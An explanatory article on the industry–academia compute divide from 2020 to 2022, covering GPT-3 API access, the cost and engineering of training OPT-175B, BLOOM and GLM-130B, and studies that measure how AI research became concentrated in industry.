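# The industry–academia compute divide and calls for public research resources, 2020–2022

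## Large language models and university research around 2020

The compute divide is the gap in computing power, or compute, between AI researchers in industry and those in universities. It became a public policy issue between 2020 and 2022, when companies trained almost all of the largest language models. Most university laboratories could not afford to train a model of that size, and often they could not examine a finished one because its owner kept it on its own servers. Academics in the United States asked for public computing facilities, and a federal task force drew up a plan for one, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The situation was fairly new. In late 2018, anyone could still download a language model that held the record on eleven standard tests and adapt it to a new task on a single chip in a few hours.

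### How a language model works

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to appear in a text, given the other words in it. The GPT models, made by the company OpenAI, predict the next word from all the words before it. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. (The units are actually tokens, fragments that average about 0.7 of a word.) OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains why learning to predict words produces useful abilities. A large, varied collection of web pages contains many passages in which people translate, summarize or answer questions, and a program that predicts those passages well picks up some of the same skills.

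The program stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into predictions. GPT-3, the main model in the events of 2020, has 175 billion parameters. They start with random values. During training, the program predicts the next word in a stretch of real text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct word more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. The final values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, examine its workings, alter it and train it further.

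Self-supervised learning requires no hand labeling, because the answers the model learns from are already in the text. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that the cost of hand labeling had put a practical limit on earlier training sets, and that self-supervised learning removes this limit. Pretraining is the long round of training on general text. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round afterwards, on a small set of examples of one task. The same Stanford report introduced the name "foundation model" for any model that its makers train once on broad data and that others can then adapt to many uses.

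The usual measure of training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, set out a simple way to count them. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so the total is six:

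training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training GPT-3 took an estimated 3.1 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, based on its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The same method gives about 5.3 × 10^20 for the larger version of BERT, Google's 2018 model, so GPT-3 took nearly 600 times as much computation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) provided by Microsoft. GPUs suit this work because they can carry out many multiplications at once.

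Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. Each token needs only two FLOP per parameter, with no adjustment of the weights afterwards, and an experiment may need a few million tokens, whereas training GPT-3 took 300 billion. Brown and colleagues put the electricity for generating 100 pages with GPT-3 at about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents. Electricity is only part of the cost, because the computer must hold all 175 billion weights in memory to produce even one word, and this takes expensive equipment. Still, running GPT-3 cost so much less than training it that a laboratory with no hope of training the model might have managed to run it, given access to the weights.

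### From downloads to an API

Google released BERT on November 2, 2018, a few weeks after the paper that described it. BERT is a language model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap. Devlin and Chang announced in *Open Sourcing BERT* (2018) that the release included the code and the pretrained models. The accompanying paper, *BERT* (2018), reports that a user needed to add only one output layer to turn the model into, for example, a question-answering system. This suited universities well. Most task-specific datasets held a few thousand or a few hundred thousand labeled examples, too few to train a strong system from scratch, and pretraining compensated for the shortage.

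Devlin and Chang also wrote that they expected most researchers who used BERT never to pretrain a model of their own. They intended this as a convenience, but it implied that academic work on language would depend on models built by others, and it soon did. According to Bommasani and colleagues, self-supervised language modeling was one of several specialties in the field before 2019, and afterwards almost everyone built on it.

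OpenAI departed from the practice of immediate release when it announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It published a small version but withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, the training code and the dataset, saying that people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI released the model in four sizes that year: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) gives the date of the final release as November 5. Meanwhile, research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the larger models. Some received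 the model under a non-commercial agreement, while others could use a secure interface that returned samples of text.

The delay had limited effect because others could build the same model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing a replica after talking to other researchers. At Brown University, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, posted the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version before OpenAI had released its largest model. The team had also rebuilt the training data, which OpenAI had withheld. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at the time, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). So in 2019 a small university team with access to enough hardware could still reproduce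 a leading model that its owner would not share.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Opinion on the staged release stayed divided, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records both the debate it caused and the continued support for the tactic.

OpenAI instead kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers. The paper appeared in May 2020, and on June 11 the company opened an API, a service through which customers send text to the servers and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Sales would pay for research, few organizations could have run such large models anyway, and the company could cut off an abusive API customer but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

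The API began as a private beta, and academics applied through a separate program. In September 2020 OpenAI reported that this program had tens of thousands of applicants and a "very limited number of researchers", with priority given to work on fairness and representation. Projects at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had already produced results. For most academics, the obstacle in the first months was getting any access at all, let alone to the weights. That obstacle went away when OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries on November 18, 2021, about seventeen months after the launch.

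On September 22, 2020, Microsoft obtained a license to GPT-3. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the license gave Microsoft "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model" so that it could build the model into its own products. OpenAI (2020) stated that nothing would change for users of the API, so academics kept the access they already had, although some people thought everyone else would lose the model because Microsoft (2020) called the license exclusive. The license showed that OpenAI was willing to share the technology beyond its API, on commercial terms, with a partner that also supplied its supercomputer.

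In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that open weights had helped academics study the internals of models. It maintained that the API had been the right way to release its flagship models. As an example, it cited several state-backed hacking groups that it had detected and shut out, which it could not have done if they had been running the models on their own machines.

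### Why a smaller model was not always enough

A university could instead study a smaller model of the same design, which costs far less to train. Most of the evidence for doubting that this would be enough comes from the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same quantity of text and compared how well they could learn from the prompt. In this procedure, called in-context learning, the experimenter writes an instruction and perhaps a few dozen worked examples into the input, and the model has to continue the pattern without any change to its weights.

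GPT-3, the largest of the eight models, could do some tasks that the smaller ones could hardly do. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions and subtractions right about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. It had memorized few of the answers, if any, since a search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models did no better than guessing, about 33%, while GPT-3 reached roughly 40% on the last round. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, putting worked examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%.

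The team tested for gender bias by checking whether the models could tell whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people in various occupations. When the right answer was the person in the occupation, GPT-3 was the only model that did better with female pronouns than with male ones (81.7% against 76.7%). The 13-billion-parameter model did equally well with both, and the rest did better with male pronouns. Someone who had studied this risk only in small models would have got the direction of the bias wrong for GPT-3. This was a single, preliminary test, and I would not rely much on the exact numbers.

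Other results point the opposite way.

As the models grew, people found it harder to tell machine-written news stories from real ones. They judged correctly 76% of the time with the smallest model, 55% with the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% with GPT-3, when guessing would score 50%. The margins of error for the last two overlap, so the smaller model would have served almost as well for studying this danger. Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth improvement with size on most of their tasks. It is hard to tell at what size the jump in arithmetic occurred, since they trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and they counted only exactly correct answers, which can make gradual progress look sudden.

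The evidence suggests that small models could stand in for large ones on many questions, but that nobody could know which questions without testing a large model too. Even the 13-billion-parameter model, which was small only by comparison, took more than 40 times as much compute as the larger BERT model, by the paper's count.

### The Stanford report on lost access

In August 2021 more than 100 people, most of them at Stanford, published the report that introduced the term "foundation models". A short passage in its introduction on a "loss in accessibility" became a standard statement of the academic complaint. The report notes that not every author held every view in it.

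According to Bommasani and colleagues, deep learning had made AI research more open over the previous decade. Scientists routinely published code and datasets, free software packages let them build on each other's work, and major conferences adopted checklists for reproducibility. Foundation models had begun to reverse this. OpenAI had not released GPT-3 at all, and had withheld the dataset for GPT-2. Even when a company published its model, as Google had with BERT, the vast majority of AI researchers could not train such a model themselves because of the computing cost and engineering difficulty.

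According to the report, academics could still do some research without training large models. Small models were enough for studying behaviors that differ only in degree with size, because performance improves predictably with scale, but not for studying abilities such as in-context learning, which had appeared only in sufficiently large models. Academics could also study published models, as a large community was doing with BERT. This work could uncover defects such as social bias, but it might not show how to design a model without them, because that would require changing the architecture or training objective and retraining at scale many times.

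The case for public compute depends mostly on this last step, which the report argues for but does not demonstrate. Nobody had shown whether bias had to be corrected in pretraining or could be corrected through fine-tuning or output filters, and only companies could run the experiment needed to settle the question.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that universities in particular should have the resources for this research, because they have social scientists, ethicists and lawyers alongside their engineers, and because companies tend to neglect work whose benefits they cannot sell. They compared this neglect to the drug industry's lack of interest in malaria. They expected the gap to persist or widen despite volunteer efforts such as EleutherAI and BigScience, which were trying to train large open models. Their main proposal was public investment like that behind the Hubble Space Telescope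 or the Large Hadron Collider, and they named the National Research Cloud, an initiative based at their own institute, as a step toward it. Because they stood to gain from such a facility, there is reason to look for measurements of the gap as well as descriptions of it.

### Compute to train, access to inspect

The Stanford complaint covers a shortage of compute and a shortage of access, which do not always occur together. Researchers who lack compute cannot train a large model, so they cannot test how different data or a different design would change it. A lack of access means they cannot examine an existing model, because its owner will not share the weights.

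Academics had full access to BERT, but few had the compute to pretrain a comparable model. For most of 2019, the full GPT-2 was closed to almost everyone, though a determined team of students could replicate it. With GPT-3, academics lacked both access and compute. Its API returned text but didn't provide the model's weights, and training it had taken roughly a hundred times the compute of GPT-2, which put replication beyond nearly every university.

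Lack of access to models and lack of compute need different remedies. A company can give researchers access to a model by sharing its weights, as Meta did for approved researchers with OPT-175B in 2022. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, justified that release by saying that restricted access had held back work on robustness, bias and toxicity. But a laboratory that receives the weights still needs enough GPUs to load a 175-billion-parameter model, and shared weights do not provide the compute to train a new one. A public facility such as the NAIRR could help provide that compute, though it could not oblige a company to open a closed model.

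## What it took to train a model of GPT-3's size

The best-documented training run of GPT-3's size outside OpenAI is that of OPT-175B, which a team at Meta trained from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. Meta later published the code and a 114-page logbook in which the engineers on duty recorded what went wrong. Readers can work out from these records what a university would have needed to do the same.

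### The arithmetic of one run

OPT-175B has the same number of parameters as GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues planned to train it on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the total is about the same as for GPT-3, 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Their dataset held only about 180 billion tokens, so the model went through much of it twice.

This count is slightly too low. Brown and colleagues left out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the passage, because it usually accounts for less than 10% of the total.

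Meta's own figure for OPT-175B is 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, over a third more, probably because the two figures count different things. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang et al., 2022) distinguishes "model FLOP", which count only the six per parameter per token, from "hardware FLOP", which include extra work that the chips do to save memory. To adjust its parameters, the program needs the intermediate values from making its prediction. Storing all of them takes too much memory, so it discards most of them and recalculates them when needed. This adds another two FLOP per parameter per token. With eight FLOP instead of six, the total for OPT-175B is 4.2 × 10^23, and attention could easily account for the remainder.

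Results from a Chinese model of similar size support this explanation. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *GLM-130B* that their chips ran at 43.3% of peak speed by the hardware count and 32.5% by the model count. The first figure is a third higher, which they attribute to recomputation.

Meta used 992 Nvidia A100s, the leading GPU of the time, and each reached up to 147 × 10^12 FLOP per second. That is a little under half of the chip's theoretical maximum, which is normal for this work. The minimum time for the run was therefore:

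(4.3 × 10^23) ÷ (992 × 147 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 34 days

This is about 0.81 million GPU-hours. The run took 63 calendar days, so the cluster made progress only a little over half the time. Reserving 992 chips for all 63 days takes 1.5 million GPU-hours, and a customer who rents a cluster pays for the idle hours too.

A university laboratory with one good server had eight A100s. At the same speed per chip, training OPT-175B on them would take 11.6 years without a break. Even this is too optimistic, because the model would not fit in the server's memory. Its weights take up two bytes each, or 350 gigabytes in total. The training program also keeps two running averages for every parameter, at four bytes each, which adds 1,400 gigabytes. Eight A100s of the larger type have only 640 gigabytes of memory in total. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*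 (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a single V100, the previous generation of chip, would need about 288 years to train GPT-3.

### The cost in dollars

Cloud companies rent GPUs by the hour, and prices vary by provider and contract length. The table shows what OPT-175B's final run would cost at three assumed prices.

| Assumed price per GPU-hour | Minimum run (0.81 million GPU-hours) | Whole cluster for 63 days (1.5 million GPU-hours) |
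|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.8 million | $1.5 million |
| $2 | $1.6 million | $3.0 million |
| $4 | $3.2 million | $6.0 million |

A professor who spent an entire three-year, $600,000 grant on GPU time at $2 an hour would get 300,000 GPU-hours, a little over a third of the minimum for one run, and have nothing left for students' salaries. Several large grants together could pay for the run, but if it failed, the group would have spent the money without getting a working model.

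The final run is also only part of the computing a project needs, since a team has to test designs and settings on smaller models first and evaluate the result afterwards. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) warns that this experimental work can in some cases use ten times the resources of the final run. Published figures for actual projects are much lower. The same paper estimates that experiments, comparison models and downtime roughly doubled the carbon footprint of OPT-175B. For BLOOM, an open model of the same size, the final run produced about 37% of the project's computing emissions, which implies a total 2.7 times as large. Emissions are only a rough guide to GPU-hours, but a budget that covered the final run alone would have been too small.

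Training GPT-3 used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, while OPT-175B used about 324, according to the comparison in *BLOOM* (2022). The paper attributes part of the improvement in emissions since GPT-3 to more efficient hardware. A group willing to train a similar model two years after OpenAI could use much less energy, but it would still need more equipment than a typical university had.

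### Splitting a model across hundreds of chips

Since the model does not fit on one server, engineers have to split the training across several, which they can do in different ways. The simplest method, data parallelism, gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different portion of the text. After each step, the chips combine their adjustments so that all the copies stay identical. This method works only if the whole model fits on one chip, and a 175-billion-parameter model is too large.

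Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across chips. A layer consists mostly of multiplications by large tables of numbers, and each chip takes some of the columns or rows. The chips then have to exchange partial results several times per layer, which is practical inside a server, where the connections are very fast. Narayanan and colleagues found that tensor parallelism works well for models of up to about 20 billion parameters on a server with eight large-memory A100s. Beyond that size, the chips have to exchange results between servers over slower links, and they spend too much time waiting.

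In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a different set of layers, and the text passes from one group to the next as on an assembly line. The program cuts each batch of text into pieces so that all the groups can work at once. But at the start of a batch the later groups have nothing to do, and at the end the earlier ones have finished. Narayanan and colleagues give the idle time, as a share of the ideal working time, as:

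idle share = (p − 1) ÷ m

Here p is the number of groups and m is the number of pieces. With eight groups and eight pieces, the idle time is seven-eighths of the working time. With 64 pieces, it falls to 11%. But in the simplest schedule, the chips must then keep the intermediate values of all 64 pieces in memory, and memory is already short. Narayanan and colleagues devised a schedule that reduces the idle time further but requires more communication.

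Large runs combine these methods, and the right combination depends on the model, the chips and the network. A bad one can halve the training speed, even on a cluster with fast connections. For a run like OPT-175B, that would double the GPU-hours from 0.8 million to 1.6 million.

Outsiders could get this part of the expertise for free. Narayanan and colleagues, of Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, published their software, Megatron-LM, and the teams behind OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used it or built on it. But training still required a cluster with a fast internal network, so eight-GPU servers scattered over a campus would not have sufficed, even if they had enough GPUs in total.

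### Broken machines and unstable training

When nearly a thousand chips train a model together, the failure of one can stop them all. Over two months, hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the OPT-175B run by hand at least 35 times. They took more than 100 servers out of service, and from the difference between that number and the number of manual restarts, they estimated that the run had also restarted automatically more than 70 times. Together, that is well over one restart a day. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, the cluster had 124 servers, so the number taken out of service was close to the cluster's total.

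For a manual restart, the engineers paused training and ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines. They then excluded those machines and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Every failure therefore wasted the time spent on the search and all the work since the last checkpoint. This helps explain why 34 days of computation took 63 days.

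Failures were much less of a problem in the BLOOM run, which used 384 chips. One or two GPUs broke each week, but this hardly slowed the training because spare servers took over automatically and the program saved a checkpoint every three hours. OPT-175B's run had at least twice as many interruptions per chip, so another group's failure rate could be far higher or lower than Meta's. Automation has since made failures easier to handle on much larger clusters. According to the talk slides on sam.onl (2026), the training run for Meta's later model Llama 3 405B had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 chips, about one every three hours, and automatic systems dealt with 99% of them.

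Training can also fail when all the machines are working. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, normally falls throughout training. In large models it sometimes shoots up, and if it doesn't come down again, a failure called divergence, the model is ruined from that point on.

Number formats seem to be a large part of why training runs diverge. To save memory and time, the program does most of its calculations with 16-bit numbers. One such format, float16, cannot represent numbers above 65,504 and rounds very small ones to zero. To protect the small numbers, the program multiplies the loss by a scaling factor and reduces the factor whenever a result becomes too large. In the OPT-175B run, Zhang and colleagues noticed that this factor fell to zero around the time of a divergence, and that the values in the model's last layer grew sharply.

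They usually went back to a checkpoint from before the trouble and continued with a lower learning rate, which makes the adjustments to the parameters smaller. They looked for a checkpoint at which the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the values in the last layer fell. Early in the run they also lowered the limit on the size of an adjustment from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler method for calculating the adjustments, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run from some divergences but not others.

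Zhang and colleagues could not properly test which of these changes had helped, because each test would have required repeating part of the run at full size. They suggest that earlier publications left out such details for the same reason. A university team in 2020 or 2021 would have found GPT-3's design in OpenAI's paper, but little about how to keep a model of that size from diverging. The OPT logbook was valuable to outsiders because it recorded how the team tried to prevent this, including the attempts that didn't work.

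BLOOM's developers had similar trouble in their early experiments. Test runs of a 104-billion-parameter model on V100 chips diverged beyond recovery, and the developers suspected that the float16 number format was the cause. For the final run, they used newer A100 chips and bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which is less precise but covers the same range as 32-bit numbers. That run had one spike in the loss, from which the model quickly recovered. The slides on sam.onl list "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM, and Zeng and colleagues describe its training similarly, but this fits the early experiments better than the final run.

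The BLOOM team could not risk losing the training run, so they also kept an extra layer that steadies the values at the model's input, accepting some loss of quality. Le Scao and colleagues had found that the layer lowered a small model's average score from 43.5% to 42.2% on a set of language tests where guessing scores about 33%.

Zeng and colleagues stayed with float16 for GLM-130B, partly so that people with older chips could use the finished model. They spent months investigating the spikes, and more than 30 preliminary trials failed. They eventually found that a spike in the adjustments to the input layer usually came a few steps before a collapse, and that shrinking these adjustments to a tenth of their size prevented most of the collapses. The final run still diverged three times late in training. BLOOM's developers solved the same problem with new hardware, which suggests that better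 chips could replace some expertise.

### The people

Someone had to be available whenever the OPT-175B training run stopped. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on a forum for machine learning students, describes the run's logbook as a record of months of round-the-clock work by nine people. This is only one reader's description, but the OPT paper also suggests a sizable staff. It lists 19 authors, all at Meta, and credits nine other people with removing infrastructure obstacles.

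Such a team is hard to assemble at a university. Academic laboratories consist mainly of doctoral students, who need to publish their own research. A student who spends months restarting a cluster at night has little to put in a thesis. Grants can pay for engineers, but a laboratory that trains a large model once has no work for them afterwards, whereas a company that trains one model after another keeps the team together and reuses its experience.

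### GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and GLM-130B

Some groups outside the largest companies trained big models in 2022. The table compares their runs with GPT-3 and OPT-175B. The compute column uses the six-FLOP formula for every model, so it leaves out recomputation. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The prompts contained no worked examples.

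| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | A100 GPUs | GPU-hours | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 | None (older chips) | Unknown | 75% |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 | 992 | 0.8 to 1.5 million | 74% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 470 billion | 0.6 | 96 | 0.18 million | 72% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 | 384 | 1.08 million | 67% |
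| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | 768 | Up to 1.1 million | 80% |

EleutherAI, the volunteer group mentioned in the Stanford report, trained GPT-NeoX-20B on chips provided by CoreWeave, a cloud company. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that training took 1,830 hours, or 76 days, on 12 servers, and that tests and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours. They released the model's weights for anyone to download, and believed that no larger model of its type was publicly available at the time.

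Training GPT-NeoX-20B took less than a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3, and the model came close to GPT-3 on several tests. It answered 78% of questions about everyday physical situations correctly, against 79% for GPT-3. It was well behind on factual knowledge, scoring 26% on a trivia test against GPT-3's 41%. GPT-3 was better at adding two-digit numbers (77% against 57%), but GPT-NeoX-20B was better at subtracting them (68% against 58%). GPT-NeoX-20B was useful for research but could not fully substitute for a model of GPT-3's size.

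Black and colleagues could not afford to test different settings at full size, so they chose the learning rate by interpolating between two values from the GPT-3 paper. They considered it almost certain that their settings were not the best. They also discovered a programming mistake in the model's layers too late to restart training, though small experiments later suggested that it did no harm. They skipped some comparisons with GPT-3 because OpenAI charged for using its API.

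BLOOM, built by the open research collaboration BigScience, is the clearest case of public support. The team trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government pays for and the national research center CNRS operates. The team had a budget of one million A100-hours, and the final run used 1,082,990 over about three and a half months. The model covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it for free, under a license that forbids certain harmful uses.

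BLOOM was weaker than GPT-3 in English. It scored lower on LAMBADA than GPT-NeoX-20B, which has a ninth as many parameters. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, it scored about 12 percentage points below GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The choice of training languages probably explains part of this. In Le Scao and colleagues' experiment with two small models, the one trained on many languages averaged 38.6% on English tests, compared with 41.7% for the one trained only on English. BLOOM generally did worse than OPT-175B on a set of English tests without examples in the prompt, but it did as well or better with one example, and it was better at summarizing text in several languages. Both models scored near chance on many of the English tests, so these comparisons are weak evidence of which was better.

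For a researcher studying language models in Arabic or Vietnamese, BLOOM was more useful than a better English model, but a company selling an English-language service had less reason to build it. Bommasani and colleagues had argued that universities should have resources for work that companies neglect, and BLOOM is an example of what public compute made possible.

Of these projects, GLM-130B, a model for English and Chinese, came closest to being a university's own work. Sixteen of its paper's 18 authors were at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team had 96 servers with eight A100s each for 60 days and trained the model from May 6 to July 3, 2022. They chose 130 billion parameters because that was the largest size other laboratories could run on a single server with eight of the smaller A100s. Storing each weight in four bits also let the model run on four RTX 3090s, which are gaming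 graphics cards, with almost no loss of accuracy.

GLM-130B has the highest score on LAMBADA, but its designers trained it to fill gaps using the text on both sides, as well as to continue a passage, which suits the test. When they restricted it to reading from left to right, it performed about as well as GPT-3 and OPT-175B. On MMLU it was 0.9 percentage points ahead of GPT-3, which is too little to matter much. These results suggest that the Tsinghua team matched GPT-3 with about the same compute, roughly two years later.

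### Universities acting alone

No university carried out any of these projects alone. A cloud company supplied the machines for GPT-NeoX-20B, and the French state supplied them for BLOOM. The GLM team worked with Zhipu.AI, a company where three of the team, including both lead authors, had been interns. Companies also did much of BLOOM's engineering. The study that settled its design had five lead authors, all of whom worked for Hugging Face or LightOn, two AI companies, though people from universities such as New York University and Brown also took part.

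These few cases are all successes. Groups that applied for a cluster and didn't get one, or whose runs failed, had less reason to publish. The successful projects still show which obstacles outsiders could overcome. Academics could learn the engineering, as the Tsinghua team did, and much of the software was free. The compute was beyond a single laboratory but not beyond a government. BLOOM used 384 chips, fewer than half as many as Meta used. But the groups still needed an outside partner willing to give them hundreds of connected chips for weeks or months.

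Black and colleagues, who released GPT-NeoX-20B, similarly concluded that large models were often out of reach for small laboratories, and that wide access to models also requires wide access to computing infrastructure. Fine-tuning their model, for instance, took far more hardware than running it, and they offered to help researchers who had none.

A single donation or allocation was also enough for only one full-size model. BLOOM's developers tested their design choices on models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, then had to assume the results would hold at 176 billion. While they were working, other researchers cast doubt on that assumption by finding that some internal features change abruptly above 6.7 billion parameters. The experiment described in the Stanford report, retraining a large model many times to see which design reduces its biases, would have required far more computing.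 Training ten versions of BLOOM would have taken nearly 11 million GPU-hours, more than ten times the GPU time BigScience had on Jean Zay.

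## How large the gap was and how it was measured

No university trained a model of GPT-3's size on its own, but a handful of training runs cannot show how much compute academics had in general or how much a shortage affected their work. Several groups have tried to measure this using records of who published papers, who built the largest models and what hardware each team reported, while a group at Georgetown University surveyed researchers. The records show a gap that widened quickly during the 2010s, but most survey respondents did not consider compute their main problem.

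### Publications after the 2012 breakthrough

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used the term "compute divide" for the difference in access to computing power between large firms and less prestigious universities. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, where researchers in the field publish much of their most important work. The papers date from 2000 to 2019. Ten of the conferences specialize in AI, and the other 47 cover fields such as software engineering and mobile computing.

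Ahmed and Wahed studied how deep learning, the technique behind BERT and GPT-3, had changed who published AI research. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep learning program trained on GPUs, won ImageNet, a yearly image recognition contest. The result surprised most experts, and few people had expected GPUs to matter so much. Firms and universities therefore could not have changed their plans in advance, so Ahmed and Wahed treated the win as a natural experiment.

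To measure the effect, they needed to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without the breakthrough. They couldn't simply compare AI conferences with other conferences, because the two groups might not have followed the same trend before 2012. They used a generalized synthetic control, which builds a prediction for each AI conference from the records of the other 47. For conference i in year t, the model is:

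papers(i,t) = α(i) + η(t) + λ(i) × f(t) + β × size(i,t) + effect(i,t) + error(i,t)

The left side is the number of papers with at least one author from a given group, such as large technology firms. On the right, α(i) is the conference's usual level, and η(t) is any change that year shared by all conferences. Trends that affect some conferences more than others are represented by f(t), and λ(i) is how strongly a conference follows them. Size is the total number of papers at the conference. The effect is zero at the 47 other conferences, and at the AI conferences before 2012.

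The method estimates the trends from the 47 other conferences over the whole period. It then uses each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate how closely that conference followed those trends, and predicts its numbers to 2019. The difference between the actual and predicted numbers is the estimated effect.

The table gives the average effect per AI conference per year. In the third column, a paper counts fully for every group with an author on it. In the last column, Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

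| Group | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences | Effect, full credit | Effect, divided credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23.2 | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 66.9 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35.4 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32.1 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20.0 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
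| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22.2 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

A negative number means fewer papers than predicted, not necessarily fewer than before. (Ahmed and Wahed give the loss for universities ranked 201–300 as 8 papers in one passage, but as 14 in their table and introduction.) The effect on the technology firms grew over time and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Large firms outside technology showed no increase.

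The gains of the firms and the elite universities overlap because they wrote many papers together. Papers by firms alone rose by about 8 per conference, while papers that firms wrote with universities rose by 41. Of those 41 additional papers, 26 had an author from a top-50 university, which accounts for about two-thirds of the elite universities' gain. The divide therefore existed within academia as well as between academia and industry. Over the 20 years, Microsoft published 3,302 papers at leading AI conferences, more than all the historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions in the United States combined.

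### Whether compute caused the change

Two checks suggest that something specific to AI happened around 2012. Ahmed and Wahed applied the same method to two software engineering conferences and found no increase in papers from large technology firms. They also repeated the analysis as if the breakthrough had come in 2009 and found no effect before 2012. A general rise in corporate publishing is therefore unlikely to explain the change.

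The checks do not explain why deep learning favored large firms. Ahmed and Wahed list three advantages these firms had: compute, large private datasets and the money to hire scarce specialists. Deep learning made all three more valuable at the same time. Ahmed and Wahed also cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

The test of compute's role used OpenAI's estimates of how much compute each year's best-known AI models required. After 2012, a rise of one standard deviation in this figure was associated with 29 more papers per conference from firms, but only 4 more from elite universities. The number of papers from universities ranked below 100 fell. However, the series has only one value per year for the whole world, so it does not show how much compute any particular firm or university had. Anything else that grew in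 the same years, such as salaries for AI researchers, could produce the same pattern. The 2019 value also makes up about 85% of the total for all 20 years, so the test largely compares 2019 with the years before it.

Ahmed and Wahed also compared the words in abstracts from AAAI, a large AI conference. Firms and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often than universities ranked 301–500, which wrote more about older methods and about computational cost. A shortage of either GPUs or deep learning specialists at the lower-ranked universities would explain this.

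The sizes of the effects are uncertain too. If firms moved researchers into AI from other parts of computer science, the other conferences would lose papers and the prediction for AI would be too low. Ahmed and Wahed accept that their later estimates for firms may be too high for this reason. The prediction also depends on conference size, and the largest conference in the data had 1,648 papers, compared with an average of 189. A relationship that holds for ordinary conferences may not hold for one that large. The study is good evidence that AI publishing became concentrated in large firms and elite universities after 2012, but much weaker evidence that compute was the reason.

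### Who built the largest models

These figures give a paper about a small experiment the same weight as the one that introduced GPT-3. Later studies counted models instead of papers. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces an article that Ahmed and Wahed wrote with Neil Thompson of MIT and published in *Science* in 2023. They identified the ten AI models with the most parameters in each year and found that industry's share, as a three-year average, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Each figure is based on only about 30 models, but the change is too large to be explained by a few chance cases.

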